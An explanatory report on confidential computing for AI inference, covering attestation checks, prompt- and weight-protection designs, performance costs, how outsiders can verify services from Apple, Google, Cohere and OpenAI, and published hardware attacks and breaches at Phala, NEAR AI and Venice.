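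The third option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. RAND's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require this. But some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key service might have to run continuously and keep its keys in encrypted memory. Wherever the service runs, its owner has to withdraw approval from old loaders with known flaws, or an attacker could start one and receive the key. The white paper also recommends logging every use of the key and keeping the service offline except when a server needs to load a high-risk model.

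Attestation can protect prompts in much the same way. The user's software obtains and checks the attestation, then encrypts the prompt with the public key it contains, so that only the program in the TEE can read the prompt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that if the provider instead decrypts the prompt before it reaches the TEE, the user still has to trust the provider. In Anthropic's plan, the API server decrypts requests, so Anthropic's promise to users would depend on protecting that server equally well. Anthropic agreed that the API server matters as much but left the details out of its post.

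Anthropic was also considering letting other organisations check the trusted code and run independent key servers. This would partly answer the objection that the company approves its own software. An outside organisation could withhold keys from a loader it had not reviewed, even if Anthropic's managers wanted to use it.

All of this was a design, not a deployed system, when it was published. Anthropic was working on an implementation, but it called its post a sketch of early research and said it was too soon to predict which features would follow. Irregular describes the white paper as a set of design principles and security considerations. Neither company reported that the system had handled a customer's request, so the design is not evidence of how anyone's prompts to Claude have been handled.

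### SpliTEE and the untrusted GPU

*SpliTEE* takes a different approach, which works with an ordinary GPU. The CPU's TEE holds the prompt and gives the GPU only the heaviest arithmetic, after disguising the numbers. Most of this arithmetic consists of multiplying a list of numbers x, derived from the prompt, by a table of weights W. The TEE adds random noise η to x, and the GPU returns W(x + η). The TEE has already calculated Wη, so it can subtract this and recover the correct answer:

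W(x + η) − Wη = Wx

For example, if the weight is 3, the private number is 5 and the noise is 100, the GPU receives 105 and returns 315. The TEE subtracts 300, the weight times the noise, and gets 15. The TEE prepares the noise in advance and uses each noise value only once. The method works only for linear operations such as this multiplication, so the TEE carries out the other steps itself.

*SpliTEE* sets the amount of noise using differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what an observer can learn from a result. It draws the noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation Δ/ε, where Δ is an upper limit on how much x could change if one token replaced another. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy, but also larger rounding errors, because a computer loses precision when it adds a big number and then subtracts it. At ε = 1, 84 of 100 test responses matched the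 unprotected model's word for word. With ε averaging about 0.08, only 10 did, although the meaning usually stayed close to that of the unprotected model's response.

An earlier system, Slalom, hides the numbers completely with random masks in modular arithmetic, but it first has to round the inputs and weights to whole numbers. When *SpliTEE* adapted Slalom for the same test, none of the responses matched exactly. Slalom can also check that the GPU's calculations are correct. *SpliTEE* omits this check and assumes that the operator will look at the data but not tamper with the calculation.

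To test whether the noise was necessary, *SpliTEE* trained a language model to reconstruct prompts from the numbers that the GPU receives. Without noise, the reconstructions of 500 test prompts scored about 80% for similarity in meaning and about 70% for shared tokens. With noise at ε = 1, similarity in meaning fell to 5%. The score for shared tokens fell to 16%, below the 21% average for two unrelated prompts. Reconstruction still failed at ε = 1,000 but worked again at ε = 2,500, which suggests a wide margin of safety against this attack.

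The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It covers one operation at a time, and a single pass through Llama-3.2-3B, the main model in the tests, sends 169 operations to the GPU. *SpliTEE*'s own rule for combining guarantees gives 169 operations at ε = 1 a total ε of √169, or 13, before allowing for the length of the prompt and response. *SpliTEE* acknowledges that it doesn't account for the total, because doing so would require an overwhelming amount of noise. The case for privacy is therefore mostly that the paper's own attack failed, and a better attack could succeed.

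*SpliTEE* also protects only prompts. The provider holds the weights and gives them to the unprotected GPU, so the method doesn't stop the provider's staff from stealing them. It is also slow, taking about 8.4 times as long to run Llama-3.2-3B as an unprotected GPU, compared with 14 times as long for a CPU running the whole model inside TDX. *SpliTEE* justifies its approach partly by saying only one GPU offers a TEE, but NVIDIA now lists several Blackwell products that do. Where a GPU with a TEE is available, it is far faster and can protect the weights too.

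### What the protection costs

NVIDIA claims that inference with confidential computing on Blackwell reaches "up to 98%" of normal performance. *Confidential LLM Inference*, from ETH Zurich, reports independent measurements, but on the older H100 and on Intel CPUs. Throughput in the table is measured in tokens produced per second.

| Source | Hardware | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
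| NVIDIA | HGX B300 (Blackwell Ultra) with Intel TDX | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B; 1,024 or 8,192 input tokens, 1,024 output tokens, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 with an AMD CPU | Llama 2 7B; various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One Intel Xeon CPU with SGX | Llama 2 7B; 1,024 input tokens, 128 output tokens | 4.8–6.2% |
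| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One Intel Xeon CPU with TDX | The same | 5.5–10.7% |

NVIDIA's headline figure describes its better results. Only two of its 14 test settings lost 2% or less, and the average performance loss was about 3.9%. The worst case, with 128 simultaneous requests and short inputs, lost 7.5%. NVIDIA also tuned the software for confidential computing, such as by changing how it times GPU programs and copies data back to the CPU, so a company using older software might lose more. But the independent H100 results are in the same range, which makes a single-digit percentage loss believable for a model that fits on one GPU.

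On a GPU, most of the slowdown from confidential computing comes from encrypting transfers and from the extra delay in starting each piece of work, so larger batches usually slow down proportionally less. CPUs encrypt their main memory, which slows every step that moves a lot of data. Running in a virtual machine accounts for 1.8 to 5.4 percentage points of TDX's slowdown, and that part would occur even without the security features.

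The evidence is thinnest for the largest models, which need many accelerators, whereas the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fits on one H100. When *Confidential LLM Inference* spread work over two CPUs, TDX's performance loss rose to between 12% and 24%, and SGX's overhead reached 230%, mainly because the software placed data in the wrong CPU's memory. The paper also reports that separate confidential machines with H100s could exchange only 3 GB per second, compared with 40 GB without protection. Blackwell's encrypted NVLink should help within a server, and NVIDIA's test used a 397-billion-parameter model. But *Confidential LLM Inference* did not test Blackwell, so its results can't confirm NVIDIA's figures for a model of that size.

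The hardware that loses the least performance to confidential computing isn't always the cheapest to run. *Confidential LLM Inference* calculated that a protected H100 could cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU with TDX when running Llama 2 7B on small batches with short inputs, because the GPU sat partly idle. The CPU's cost advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128. Intel helped fund the study and supplied hardware, which is a reason for some caution about a result that favours its CPUs.

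## How an outsider checks an attestation

A customer can't tell from a response whether it came from protected hardware, because a provider could run ordinary servers, call them confidential and return the same answers. Only the attestation distinguishes the two cases, and it is only as reliable as the checks that the customer's software (the client) makes before sending a prompt.

### The checks in order

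The attestation of a confidential virtual machine includes the measurement M, the version v of the processor's firmware (its built-in software), a flag d that is 1 if debug mode is on, and a field r that software in the TEE can fill. The processor signs all four together. A careful client then checks the attestation in seven steps.

1. The client sends the server a fresh random number n, called a nonce. The TEE hashes the nonce together with its public key K, puts the result in the free field, so that r = H(n, K), and returns the signed attestation along with K. Without a nonce, the operator could replay an old attestation, for instance from a machine whose private key somebody has since extracted.
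2. The client checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the key in that processor up to the chip maker's root key. Each certificate is a signed statement that the key below it is genuine. A client that skipped this step would accept a forgery, because the operator could write a program that imitates a TEE and sign any measurement with a home-made key.
3. The client compares v with the oldest firmware version it considers safe. Otherwise the operator could use a genuine processor with old firmware and read the TEE's memory through a flaw that the chip maker has already fixed.
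4. The client checks that d = 0. Debug mode lets the host read a TEE's memory so that developers can find faults, and turning it on doesn't change the measurement. If the client ignored the flag, the operator could run exactly the approved software and still read every prompt.
5. The client compares M with the reference value. Without this comparison, the operator could load a version of the software that saves prompts to a file.
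6. The client calculates H(n, K) from its own nonce and the key it received, and compares the result with r. If it didn't, the operator could fetch a genuine attestation from an honest machine and pass it on with a different key. The client would then encrypt the prompt to the operator.
7. The client encrypts the prompt with K and sends it, but only if every check has succeeded. If the client merely recorded a failure and carried on, the operator would not need to forge anything.

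Phala's *Private Inference*, a page from a company that runs AI models in TEEs, describes a client of this kind. The client sends a nonce, verifies the Intel attestation on the user's computer, and can compare the software with hashes the user fixed in advance, and Phala takes no part in deciding whether the attestation is accepted.

Programmers can make mistakes even in the last step, checking that the other side's key matches its attestation. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reviewed a Google service of that name for the security firm NCC Group. If no attestation had succeeded, the function that did this check in the service's connection software had nothing to compare and reported success. The reviewers did not expect this to happen in normal use, but they advised Google to make the function return a failure in that case.

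On an AI server, somebody also has to check the GPU's attestation. *Challenging the boundaries of CC*, the security firm CENSUS's test of Google Cloud machines with H100 GPUs, used Intel's service to validate the CPU and NVIDIA's to validate the GPU. The client can make both checks itself, or it can leave the GPU check to the virtual machine's software, whose measurement it has already approved. If nobody checks the GPU, the operator could attach one with its protected mode turned off.

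Large services also pass a prompt through several machines, and the client usually receives the attestation of only one. Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* traces such a chain at Venice, an AI service with an encrypted tier. The client encrypts the prompt to a gateway in a TEE. The gateway decrypts it, checks the next machine's attestation and forwards the prompt over a connection tied to that machine's key. The user never sees the later checks, but can rely on them if the gateway's measured code performs them and stops if one fails.

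Repeating the checks with every request would reveal that the operator had moved the service to a machine with different software. It wouldn't reveal that an intruder had later taken control of the running program through a bug, because the measurement records what the machine loaded at launch. The software itself has to protect against that. Apple, for example, builds its Private Cloud Compute servers so that they can't load or generate new code while running, and leaves out remote logins and debugging tools.

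### From a matching hash to known behaviour

A matching measurement proves only that the machine is running the program the operator named. If that program sends every prompt to the operator, and the operator publishes the program's measurement as the reference value, all seven steps still succeed. Somebody has to examine the program to learn what it does.

Published source code is the easiest form of a program to examine, but a TEE runs a binary, the machine code that a compiler produces from the source. Two people who compile the same source often get binaries with different hashes, because compilers and packaging tools insert dates and folder names and don't always put files in the same order. An outsider therefore can't tell an innocent difference from a hidden change, and the operator could publish clean source while running something else.

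A reproducible build removes these accidental differences. The developers fix the version of every tool and library, set all dates to a constant and put the files in a fixed order, so that anyone who compiles the source gets the same binary, bit for bit. An outsider can then build the software, calculate its measurement and compare that with the attestation. The comparison also reveals whether an intruder has tampered with the software through the company's build server, provided somebody rebuilds it on a clean machine.

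A company without reproducible builds can still publish its binaries. Researchers can take these apart to see what runs, including anything a compromised compiler added, but the work is slow because compiling usually strips out the names and comments that make source code readable. The company can also sign a statement that a binary was built from particular source code, but anyone relying on that statement has to trust the signing key. Anderson and colleagues noticed that Google's instructions for auditors did not explain how to confirm that the signing keys were the right ones, so an auditor following them would have accepted a signature made with any key.

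A provider can target a single user even if its published software is trustworthy and reproducible. Suppose it runs the reviewed version for a million users but runs a version that saves prompts when one journalist connects. Both versions can produce valid attestations. If clients download the reference value from the provider's website, the provider can send the journalist's client a value that matches the altered version, and no check will fail.

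A software transparency log makes this attack visible. The provider adds the measurement of each release to a public list that allows additions but no deletions, and clients refuse any machine whose measurement isn't on it. The journalist's client will therefore accept the special version only if its measurement is on the list, where anyone can see it. Short mathematical proofs let a client confirm that an entry is on the list, and let observers confirm that the log's operator isn't showing different lists to different people.

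The log doesn't stop the provider from running bad software. A hash in the log shows only that another release exists, so somebody has to obtain the release and inspect it. Apple promises to publish each Private Cloud Compute release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the corresponding software update comes out. A prompt could therefore go to software that no outsider has yet been able to inspect. Until publication, the user's protection is that Apple knows it can't withdraw the log entry unnoticed.

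Apple also makes it harder to single out the journalist. The device sends its request through a relay run by another company, which hides the device's internet address. To show that it may use the service, the device presents a single-use credential that doesn't identify its owner. Apple's load balancer picks a small group of servers without knowing who is asking, and the device encrypts the request only to those servers. An attacker who controlled one server could read a small share of all requests, but couldn't steer a chosen person's requests to it.

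### A setting inside the measurement and one outside it

What an outsider can learn from an attestation depends on what the hardware measures. Suppose a server loads an operating system, then an inference program, then a settings file containing the line `save_prompts = no`. Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example gives each piece a three-digit hash. The running value starts at 0. To measure each piece, the hardware multiplies the running value by 7, adds the piece's hash and keeps the last three digits.

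| Piece loaded | Running value with `save_prompts = no` | Running value with `save_prompts = yes` |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system (hash 412) | 412 | 412 |
| Inference program (hash 095) | 979 | 979 |
| Settings file (hash 630 with "no", 218 with "yes") | 483 | 071 |

In the reviewed version, the last step is 7 × 979 + 630 = 7,483, so the measurement is 483. Changing "no" to "yes" changes the settings file's hash, so the last step becomes 7 × 979 + 218 = 7,071 and the measurement becomes 071. The client accepts only 483, so it does not send the prompt. An operator could easily design another settings file that produces 483 under this toy rule, but doing the same with a real cryptographic hash is infeasible.

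Now suppose the settings file doesn't contain the line, and the inference program instead fetches the setting for saving prompts from the operator's control server after launch. The hardware measures the program, including the instruction to fetch the setting, but not the value it receives. The measurement is the same whether the value turns saving on or off, so the client sends the prompt in both cases. A reviewer could discover the danger by reading the program, but no attestation would show which value the operator sent.

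Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system that withholds the key from an approved program if someone starts it with different options. Confidential AI had to add this protection because its attestations cover a whole virtual machine at launch, before the machine starts customers' programs. Without it, two different programs on the same machine would present identical attestations, and either could obtain the other's key. At Venice, Bednar found a setting that the attestation doesn't measure. The operator may be able to add a remote-login key to the TEE, and the attestation doesn't show whether it has.

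An attestation may not cover settings and programs that change after launch. Developers can address this by measuring every security-relevant setting, or by having the measured software reject settings that it receives later. They can also put a hash of late-loaded programs in the free field of a new attestation. Cohere's encrypted service enforces an open-source policy on the programs in its virtual machine while the machine runs. A reviewer of any such service needs both the code and a list of everything that can change after launch.

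### What outsiders can check in today's services

The table compares four services on the evidence that an outsider can use.

| Service | Who compares the attestation with the reference value | Source code | Binaries | Public log of software | Published outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute, on Apple's servers | The user's device | Some security components | Every production release, within 90 days | Yes | Audit of how Apple sets up servers |
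| Google Private AI Compute | Google's internal systems | The connection library | Hashes only | Yes, but clients don't check it | NCC Group, 2025 |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Intel's service, whose result the client checks | Virtual machine build process, policy and programs, according to Cohere | Outsiders can rebuild the virtual machine image | None named | None named |
| OpenAI Private Inference, limited test | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

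Meta has a similar system for WhatsApp, called Private Processing. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists Meta among the companies with private AI clouds in production, but this listing doesn't show how much of the system an outsider can verify.

Among the four in the table, Apple gives researchers the most to work with. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that run on an ordinary Mac. With them, researchers can check that the log is consistent, download the binaries for each release, start a release in a virtual machine and modify it to see how it behaves. Apple offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that takes control of a server, and up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover.

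Apple's published source includes the code that creates and checks attestations, and the filter that limits what a server can write to its logs. Its licence restricts how people may use it. Because the rest of the source isn't public, outsiders can't rebuild a complete release and must study the binaries instead. The research version differs slightly from the real servers in its kernel and start-up process.

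EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) concludes that Apple's controls for setting up its servers worked from May 2025 to April 2026. Those controls matter because they determine which machines receive the certificates that users' devices look for, but the audit is not a review of the code. EY intends the report for Apple, its enterprise customers and members of its security research programme, and tells everyone else not to rely on it.

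Apple's extension to Google Cloud is at an earlier stage. Apple has promised to publish all the binaries and to let researchers use live servers in a research mode. It planned to phase in the full set of protections during a preview in the summer of 2026. Google Cloud says the two companies have also built open-source software for the host machines, so that outsiders can inspect the layer beneath the virtual machines.

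Google's own Private AI Compute gives users much less to check. The client encrypts its data with a fixed, built-in public key, so only a holder of the matching private key can read it. Google's key store uses the private key on behalf of a server only if the server has a token from Borg Prime, the system that manages programs across Google's network. Borg Prime checks the server's attestation before issuing the token, but users have to rely on Google's assurance that the server passed.

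Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says Google publishes hashes of its server programs before they handle any traffic. But the client doesn't check the running server against that list, so Google could still run an unlisted program. Anderson and colleagues reported that only Google and auditors with access to its internal systems could verify the components. Anderson's team also couldn't tell whether some programs depended on settings that the log leaves out, which is the gap in the example above. Google said it would later let outside experts inspect the attestations.

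Anderson and colleagues concluded that the design protects users well against a rogue administrator, and that user data could leak only if Google "as a whole organization" decided to allow it. They considered this power unavoidable because Google designs the AI chips and could build a leak into them. Google does have that power over the chips, but this doesn't justify leaving the user's device out of the attestation check. Building a secret channel into a chip takes years and leaves physical evidence, whereas Google could issue a false token in software without any client noticing. Apple also designs its own chips, yet its devices check attestations against a public log.

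*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026) reports the launch of Cohere's newer service on 16 September 2026. Cohere says that the TEE creates its own encryption keys and that the virtual machine's build process is open source and reproducible. The build process could give outsiders more than Apple does, because they could rebuild the image and compare measurements without taking apart a binary.

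Cohere's documentation describes the programs inside the virtual machine as already open source, while Kerner writes that Cohere plans to open the full serving software, so it is unclear how much of the code is available. Kerner also found it unclear whether verification happens once, when the machine starts, or with every request. A Cohere director told Kerner that every response comes with an attestation report. This would help a customer keep records, but a report that comes with the response arrives too late to protect the prompt it answers.

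The reference values are another weak point. Cohere registers them with Intel Trust Authority, an online service that checks attestations and issues signed results, so a favourable result means that the machine matches the values Cohere registered. Cohere's documentation doesn't mention a public log that would reveal whether Cohere had registered a second set of values for one customer. A customer could still detect this by rebuilding the software and comparing measurements, but would have to do so for every update.

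OpenAI has not yet given outsiders a way to check the claim that its Private Inference service keeps the company from accessing user data. iXBT's *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the test on 25 November 2026 and that the service uses confidential computing. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds that OpenAI has not disclosed how the service works, who is testing it or when it will launch. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a companion product that screens for misuse, but the article doesn't mention attestation.

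### What the outsider still has to trust

Cohere lists its trusted computing base in unusual detail:

- the CPU's hardware and firmware
- the GPU's hardware and firmware
- Intel Trust Authority
- the build process for the virtual machine
- the policy and programs inside the virtual machine
- the customer's own computer

Cohere excludes itself, the cloud provider, the network and the software that assigns work to machines from the parties a customer must trust. But Cohere also chooses the code inside the virtual machine, so customers still have to trust Cohere until someone independent has read and rebuilt that code. Some firmware from the chip makers and cloud platforms is closed source. The attestation can show that this firmware is genuine and which version is running, but customers can't inspect its code.

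A longer list doesn't always mean a weaker design. For its service on Google Cloud, Apple counts all the software from the firmware and host system up as trusted, because it doesn't want to depend on the TEE alone to stop an attack from the host. This gives reviewers more to examine, but Apple also applies its publication and access rules to software that Cohere's design treats as hostile and leaves unchecked.

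Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the chip maker, which could build a hidden way to read the TEE's memory or use its root key to certify a false processor. Someone who stole the key from a single genuine processor could also forge attestations, since the client sees only a valid signature, not the machine that produced it. Bednar argues that Intel would not risk its reputation to help a small AI provider deceive its customers. That argument is reasonable for a small provider, but it is weaker if a government compels the chip maker, and it doesn't apply if the chip maker is also the operator.

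Apple controls and records how it makes its own servers. Staff photograph the components at high resolution before sealing each server, several teams check the server again at the data centre, and an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. On Google Cloud, Apple instead requires attestations from at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data. A forger would then need each vendor's key. Apple also keeps a permanent ledger of the Google hardware, so a server with a stolen key would have to match an entry there.

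The client performs all the checks, and it often comes from the provider being checked. Apple writes the iPhone software that decides whether to trust Apple's servers, although it has published that software's source code. Bednar's client for Venice comes from outside the company and runs on the user's computer. An attestation check in a web page is more vulnerable, because whoever runs the website can send a single visitor a version of the page that skips the check.

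Reviewers also depend on the company they are reviewing. NCC Group's review for Google took ten consultants a total of 100 person-days and left out the AMD-based confidential computing platform that Google's front-end servers run on. The consultants looked only briefly at more than 370 internal services that the system could contact. They lacked permission to inspect crash records directly, so they watched over a shared screen while Google crashed three programs and showed that none saved a copy of its memory. The published report discloses all of this, so readers can judge how far to rely on it.

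## How confidential computing has failed

Past failures are a good guide to where a reviewer with limited time should look. Confidential computing keeps the operator out only if nobody tampers with the server's memory, the provider has switched the protection on, and the software in the TEE has no serious flaws. The encryption must also cover every part of a request that matters, and the size and timing of the traffic must reveal nothing. Since the autumn of 2025, researchers and intruders have found systems in which at least one of these assumptions was false.

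### Attacks on the memory wiring

The processor encrypts a TEE's data before sending it across the motherboard to the memory modules. In autumn 2025, two groups of academics published three attacks on this traffic, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Earlier research had estimated that such a set-up would cost around $170,000, but none of the new ones cost more than $1,000.

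The attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. Encryption has to keep up with hundreds of gigabytes per second, so chip makers chose a fast method that always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, as Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains. If a memory location holds either "yes" or "no", an observer who learns which ciphertext stands for "yes" can read that location from then on without breaking the cipher. The method also doesn't detect when someone replaces current ciphertext with an older copy.

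WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, uses a passive interposer to exploit the first of these weaknesses in Intel's SGX. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers' equipment can be built from second-hand electronics. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting a machine's attestation key takes 45 minutes. Anyone who holds that key can pose as genuine SGX hardware "while in fact running code in an exposed manner", the researchers said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025).

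Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, tampers with memory as well as observing it. Its interposer behaves normally at first and later redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. The interposer costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. The attack let the researchers read and write SGX memory at will and falsify the attestation of AMD SEV-SNP virtual machines. Intel and AMD had issued software fixes after the same team's BadRAM attack in 2024, but these did not remove the weakness in the hardware.

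WireTap and Battering RAM work only on servers with older DDR4 memory. *TEE.fail*, by the Georgia Tech and Purdue group, extended the listening attack to DDR5, which the newest servers use. The group extracted keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, including in some cases attestation keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status", according to a statement in The Hacker News. They also passed the attestation checks for NVIDIA's confidential computing while running GPU work outside a TEE, so the attack affects the hardware that large AI models run on.

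| Attack | Memory | Protection broken | Processors | Equipment cost | Forged attestations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Under $1,000 | Yes |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Third-generation Intel Xeon; AMD servers with DDR4 | Under €50 | Yes |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Fourth- and fifth-generation Intel Xeon, Xeon 6; AMD EPYC up to Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | Yes, including for work on NVIDIA GPUs |

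An attacker has to open the server to fit an interposer. According to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, and the attack itself takes three minutes.

### Why it matters who owns the building

Intel and AMD both treat these attacks as outside their security guarantees. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) refers to Intel's earlier statement that such attacks were out of scope and leaves it unchanged. In its reply to the two DDR4 attacks, Intel had said that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand someone with an interposer. In terms of the prevention property described earlier, both companies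 exclude every run with an interposer from T, the set of runs the guarantee covers.

That is a defensible choice for some customers. A company that rents machines from a large cloud host may worry mainly about other tenants, remote intruders and a dishonest administrator at a keyboard. A guarded data centre already keeps most of these people away from the motherboard, and stronger memory encryption would slow the machines down. But confidential computing is also sold as protection from the operator itself, and the operator, or the host it rents from, owns the building. An operator with its own data centre already meets the two conditions that make TEE.fail hard for a burglar, because its technicians replace memory modules as part of their job and its administrators control the kernel.

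Guarding the data centre doesn't solve the problem, because a stolen attestation key works anywhere. Suppose an AI provider rents servers in a well-guarded building that its own staff cannot enter. The provider could buy one server of the same type, extract its attestation key in an office, and answer customers from an unprotected machine. Every check by a customer's client would succeed. A client that accepts any genuine processor therefore relies on the physical security of every such processor in the world, including those for sale second-hand.

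The chip maker can revoke a key once it learns of the theft, but if the thief is careful it has no reason to look. A more promising defence is to accept only particular machines whose location somebody has confirmed. Apple does this for one service by keeping a permanent ledger of the Google hardware it uses. After TEE.fail, Phala, the provider of AI models in TEEs whose client appeared in the last section, proposed a shared scheme called Proof-of-Cloud. Phala said it was working on the scheme with Intel, Secret Network and NEAR AI, another provider of confidential inference, and planned to extend it to the big cloud platforms. The scheme would stop the provider with a server in its office, but the owner of an approved building could still fit an interposer there, so the customer would have to trust that owner.

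Phala's response to WireTap shows how hard it is to escape such attacks by changing products. Phala told operators of its SGX machines to take them out of service and moved towards TDX and NVIDIA's confidential computing, while assuring users that WireTap had not affected it. TEE.fail then worked against TDX too. There is no public evidence that anyone has used an interposer to steal prompts or model weights from a commercial AI service, although a successful theft would leave little evidence for an outsider to find.

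### Phala's server in bypass mode

The known thefts of prompts from confidential services required no soldering. In November 2026 the API router OpenRouter dropped three of its AI providers after an experiment by the security firm Dragos revealed that prompts were leaking. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that OpenRouter did not name them, and published lists of the three differ, but all include Phala. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenRouter had been sending Phala about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, and sent it none after 11 November.

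Phala offers only inference in TEEs, which should have kept an intruder on the host from reading prompts. According to Miller, the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, so the protection was not in use. The intruder also had to break into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. Miller concludes that a properly used TEE should have stopped the attack.

Phala's own disclosure is the only source for what was lost. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises it and reports that an attacker compromised a server that handled OpenRouter's requests for one DeepSeek model on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. The uncertain end date makes it harder for customers to decide which passwords to change. The attacker also obtained application credentials from the affected virtual machines. Phala and the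 other providers involved said they were tightening their controls and advised users to replace any secrets that might have been in their prompts.

Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier reported that some of Phala's production traffic passed through software left in a development bypass mode. In May 2026 *Is private inference real yet?*, a website that checks several providers' attestations every day, failed Phala's models on a requirement that there be no back doors or debugging paths. The site lists back doors among the things its automatic checks can't detect, so someone had to find this one by studying the set-up. An ordinary client that checks only for a valid signature would have kept sending prompts.

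Phala had suffered another breach that year, this time through a management system outside the TEE. According to Phala's timeline, an attacker began scanning customers' workspaces on 31 May, then spent about seven hours building and testing tools on the attacker's own confidential virtual machines. The first confirmed change to a customer's machine came at 22:26. The attacker later pushed an altered start-up script to many machines, slowly enough to avoid notice. A customer reported something odd at 14:47 the next day, and Phala fixed the flaw an hour later. By then the attacker had been changing customers' machines for about 17 hours. Phala acknowledges that a customer noticed before its own monitoring did.

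Encrypting the TEE's memory did not help in that case, because the management system could change what the machine did at startup. A reviewer therefore needs to ask who can restart or reconfigure a confidential machine. Phala was unusually candid about the delay in its timeline, which gives customers more useful information than most providers' incident reports do.

### NEAR AI and flaws inside the TEE

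An intruder broke into one of NEAR AI's inference servers while its confidential computing protection was switched on. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that the intruder ran code inside the server's TEE by exploiting a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that runs models on NEAR AI's servers. On 8 November the intruder could have observed requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

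From that server the intruder reached other systems. NEAR AI confirmed these losses:

- account details of about 100 users of a discontinued chat product, including names and email addresses
- chat history, settings and logs from 18 software agents on an older service that did not use TEEs
- the access keys of two cloud customers, which had appeared in logs

NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had opened conversations stored in its chat product or files that users had uploaded to it. It replaced its credentials, patched SGLang on all its servers and notified the users whose data the intruder had taken. It also pointed out that confidential computing does not protect against this kind of flaw, and it plans to examine the software inside the enclave as rigorously as the enclave itself.

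Miller's account suggests that NEAR AI's own choices mattered at least as much as SGLang, which the report blames. SGLang has administrative functions for replacing a model's weights, and one of them can run data it receives as code. An administrator password is supposed to protect these functions, but NEAR AI's published settings never set one. A second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy, let outside requests reach these functions. Miller cites the public settings files and the later fix, so readers can check this part of his account.

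Miller dates the intrusion to 6 to 8 November, while NEAR AI mentions only the 8th. Both may be right, since the intruder may not have been able to watch requests at first. But a customer who sent something sensitive on the 6th or 7th can't tell from NEAR AI's report whether the intruder could have seen it. The attestation doesn't help either, because the intruder took over the software after launch. After such a takeover, the system no longer prevents access, and the customer needs to know what the intruder read. NEAR AI describes what the intruder could have seen on the server, but not which prompts they copied.

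Outside reviewers had nearly caught the problem. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had reviewed every version of NEAR AI's software since July. According to Miller, its reviews noted in August that the administrative functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy blocked outside access to them. They missed that one function could run code and that the proxy could let a request through. Public source code made these reviews possible, but by November nobody had acted on the August warning about the password.

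Flaws of this kind are likely because the software that serves a model is large and changes quickly. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM, a popular alternative to SGLang, has 146,000 lines of code and 31 publicly listed vulnerabilities. PyTorch, a library that much AI software depends on, has 2.4 million lines. Developers made about 7,500 changes to vLLM in a year and about 5,000 to SGLang. Within about six months of a review, either program would be quite different, and each change also produces a new TEE measurement to check.

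Shi and colleagues also showed that one user's data can reach another without leaving the GPU in readable form. They exploited a known flaw to take control of an old version of vLLM, then made it use the first user's stored context when answering everyone else. Two simulated users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, and the model greeted both as Alice. Even a TEE that kept the operator out perfectly would not have prevented this, because the software inside it mixed the users' data. Ordinary bugs can have a similar effect. In 2023, a caching bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats.

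### The unprotected reply key at Venice

Venice's weakness was in the protocol for exchanging encrypted messages, and exposing it didn't require a broken processor or a program crash. Venice resells models that run in other companies' TEEs, and in its encrypted tier its servers only relay the ciphertext. The user's client must encrypt the prompt and also supply its own public key, which the TEE uses to encrypt the answer.

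Miller reports that this reply key travelled outside the encryption, in a plain header that Venice's server rewrites on every request. Nothing tied the key to the prompt. An insider at Venice, or anyone who broke into its servers, could therefore substitute another key, and the TEE would encrypt the answer to the wrong person. This could happen even if the client checked the attestation correctly and sent the prompt to the right program, because the client checked the key used to encrypt the prompt but not the reply key.

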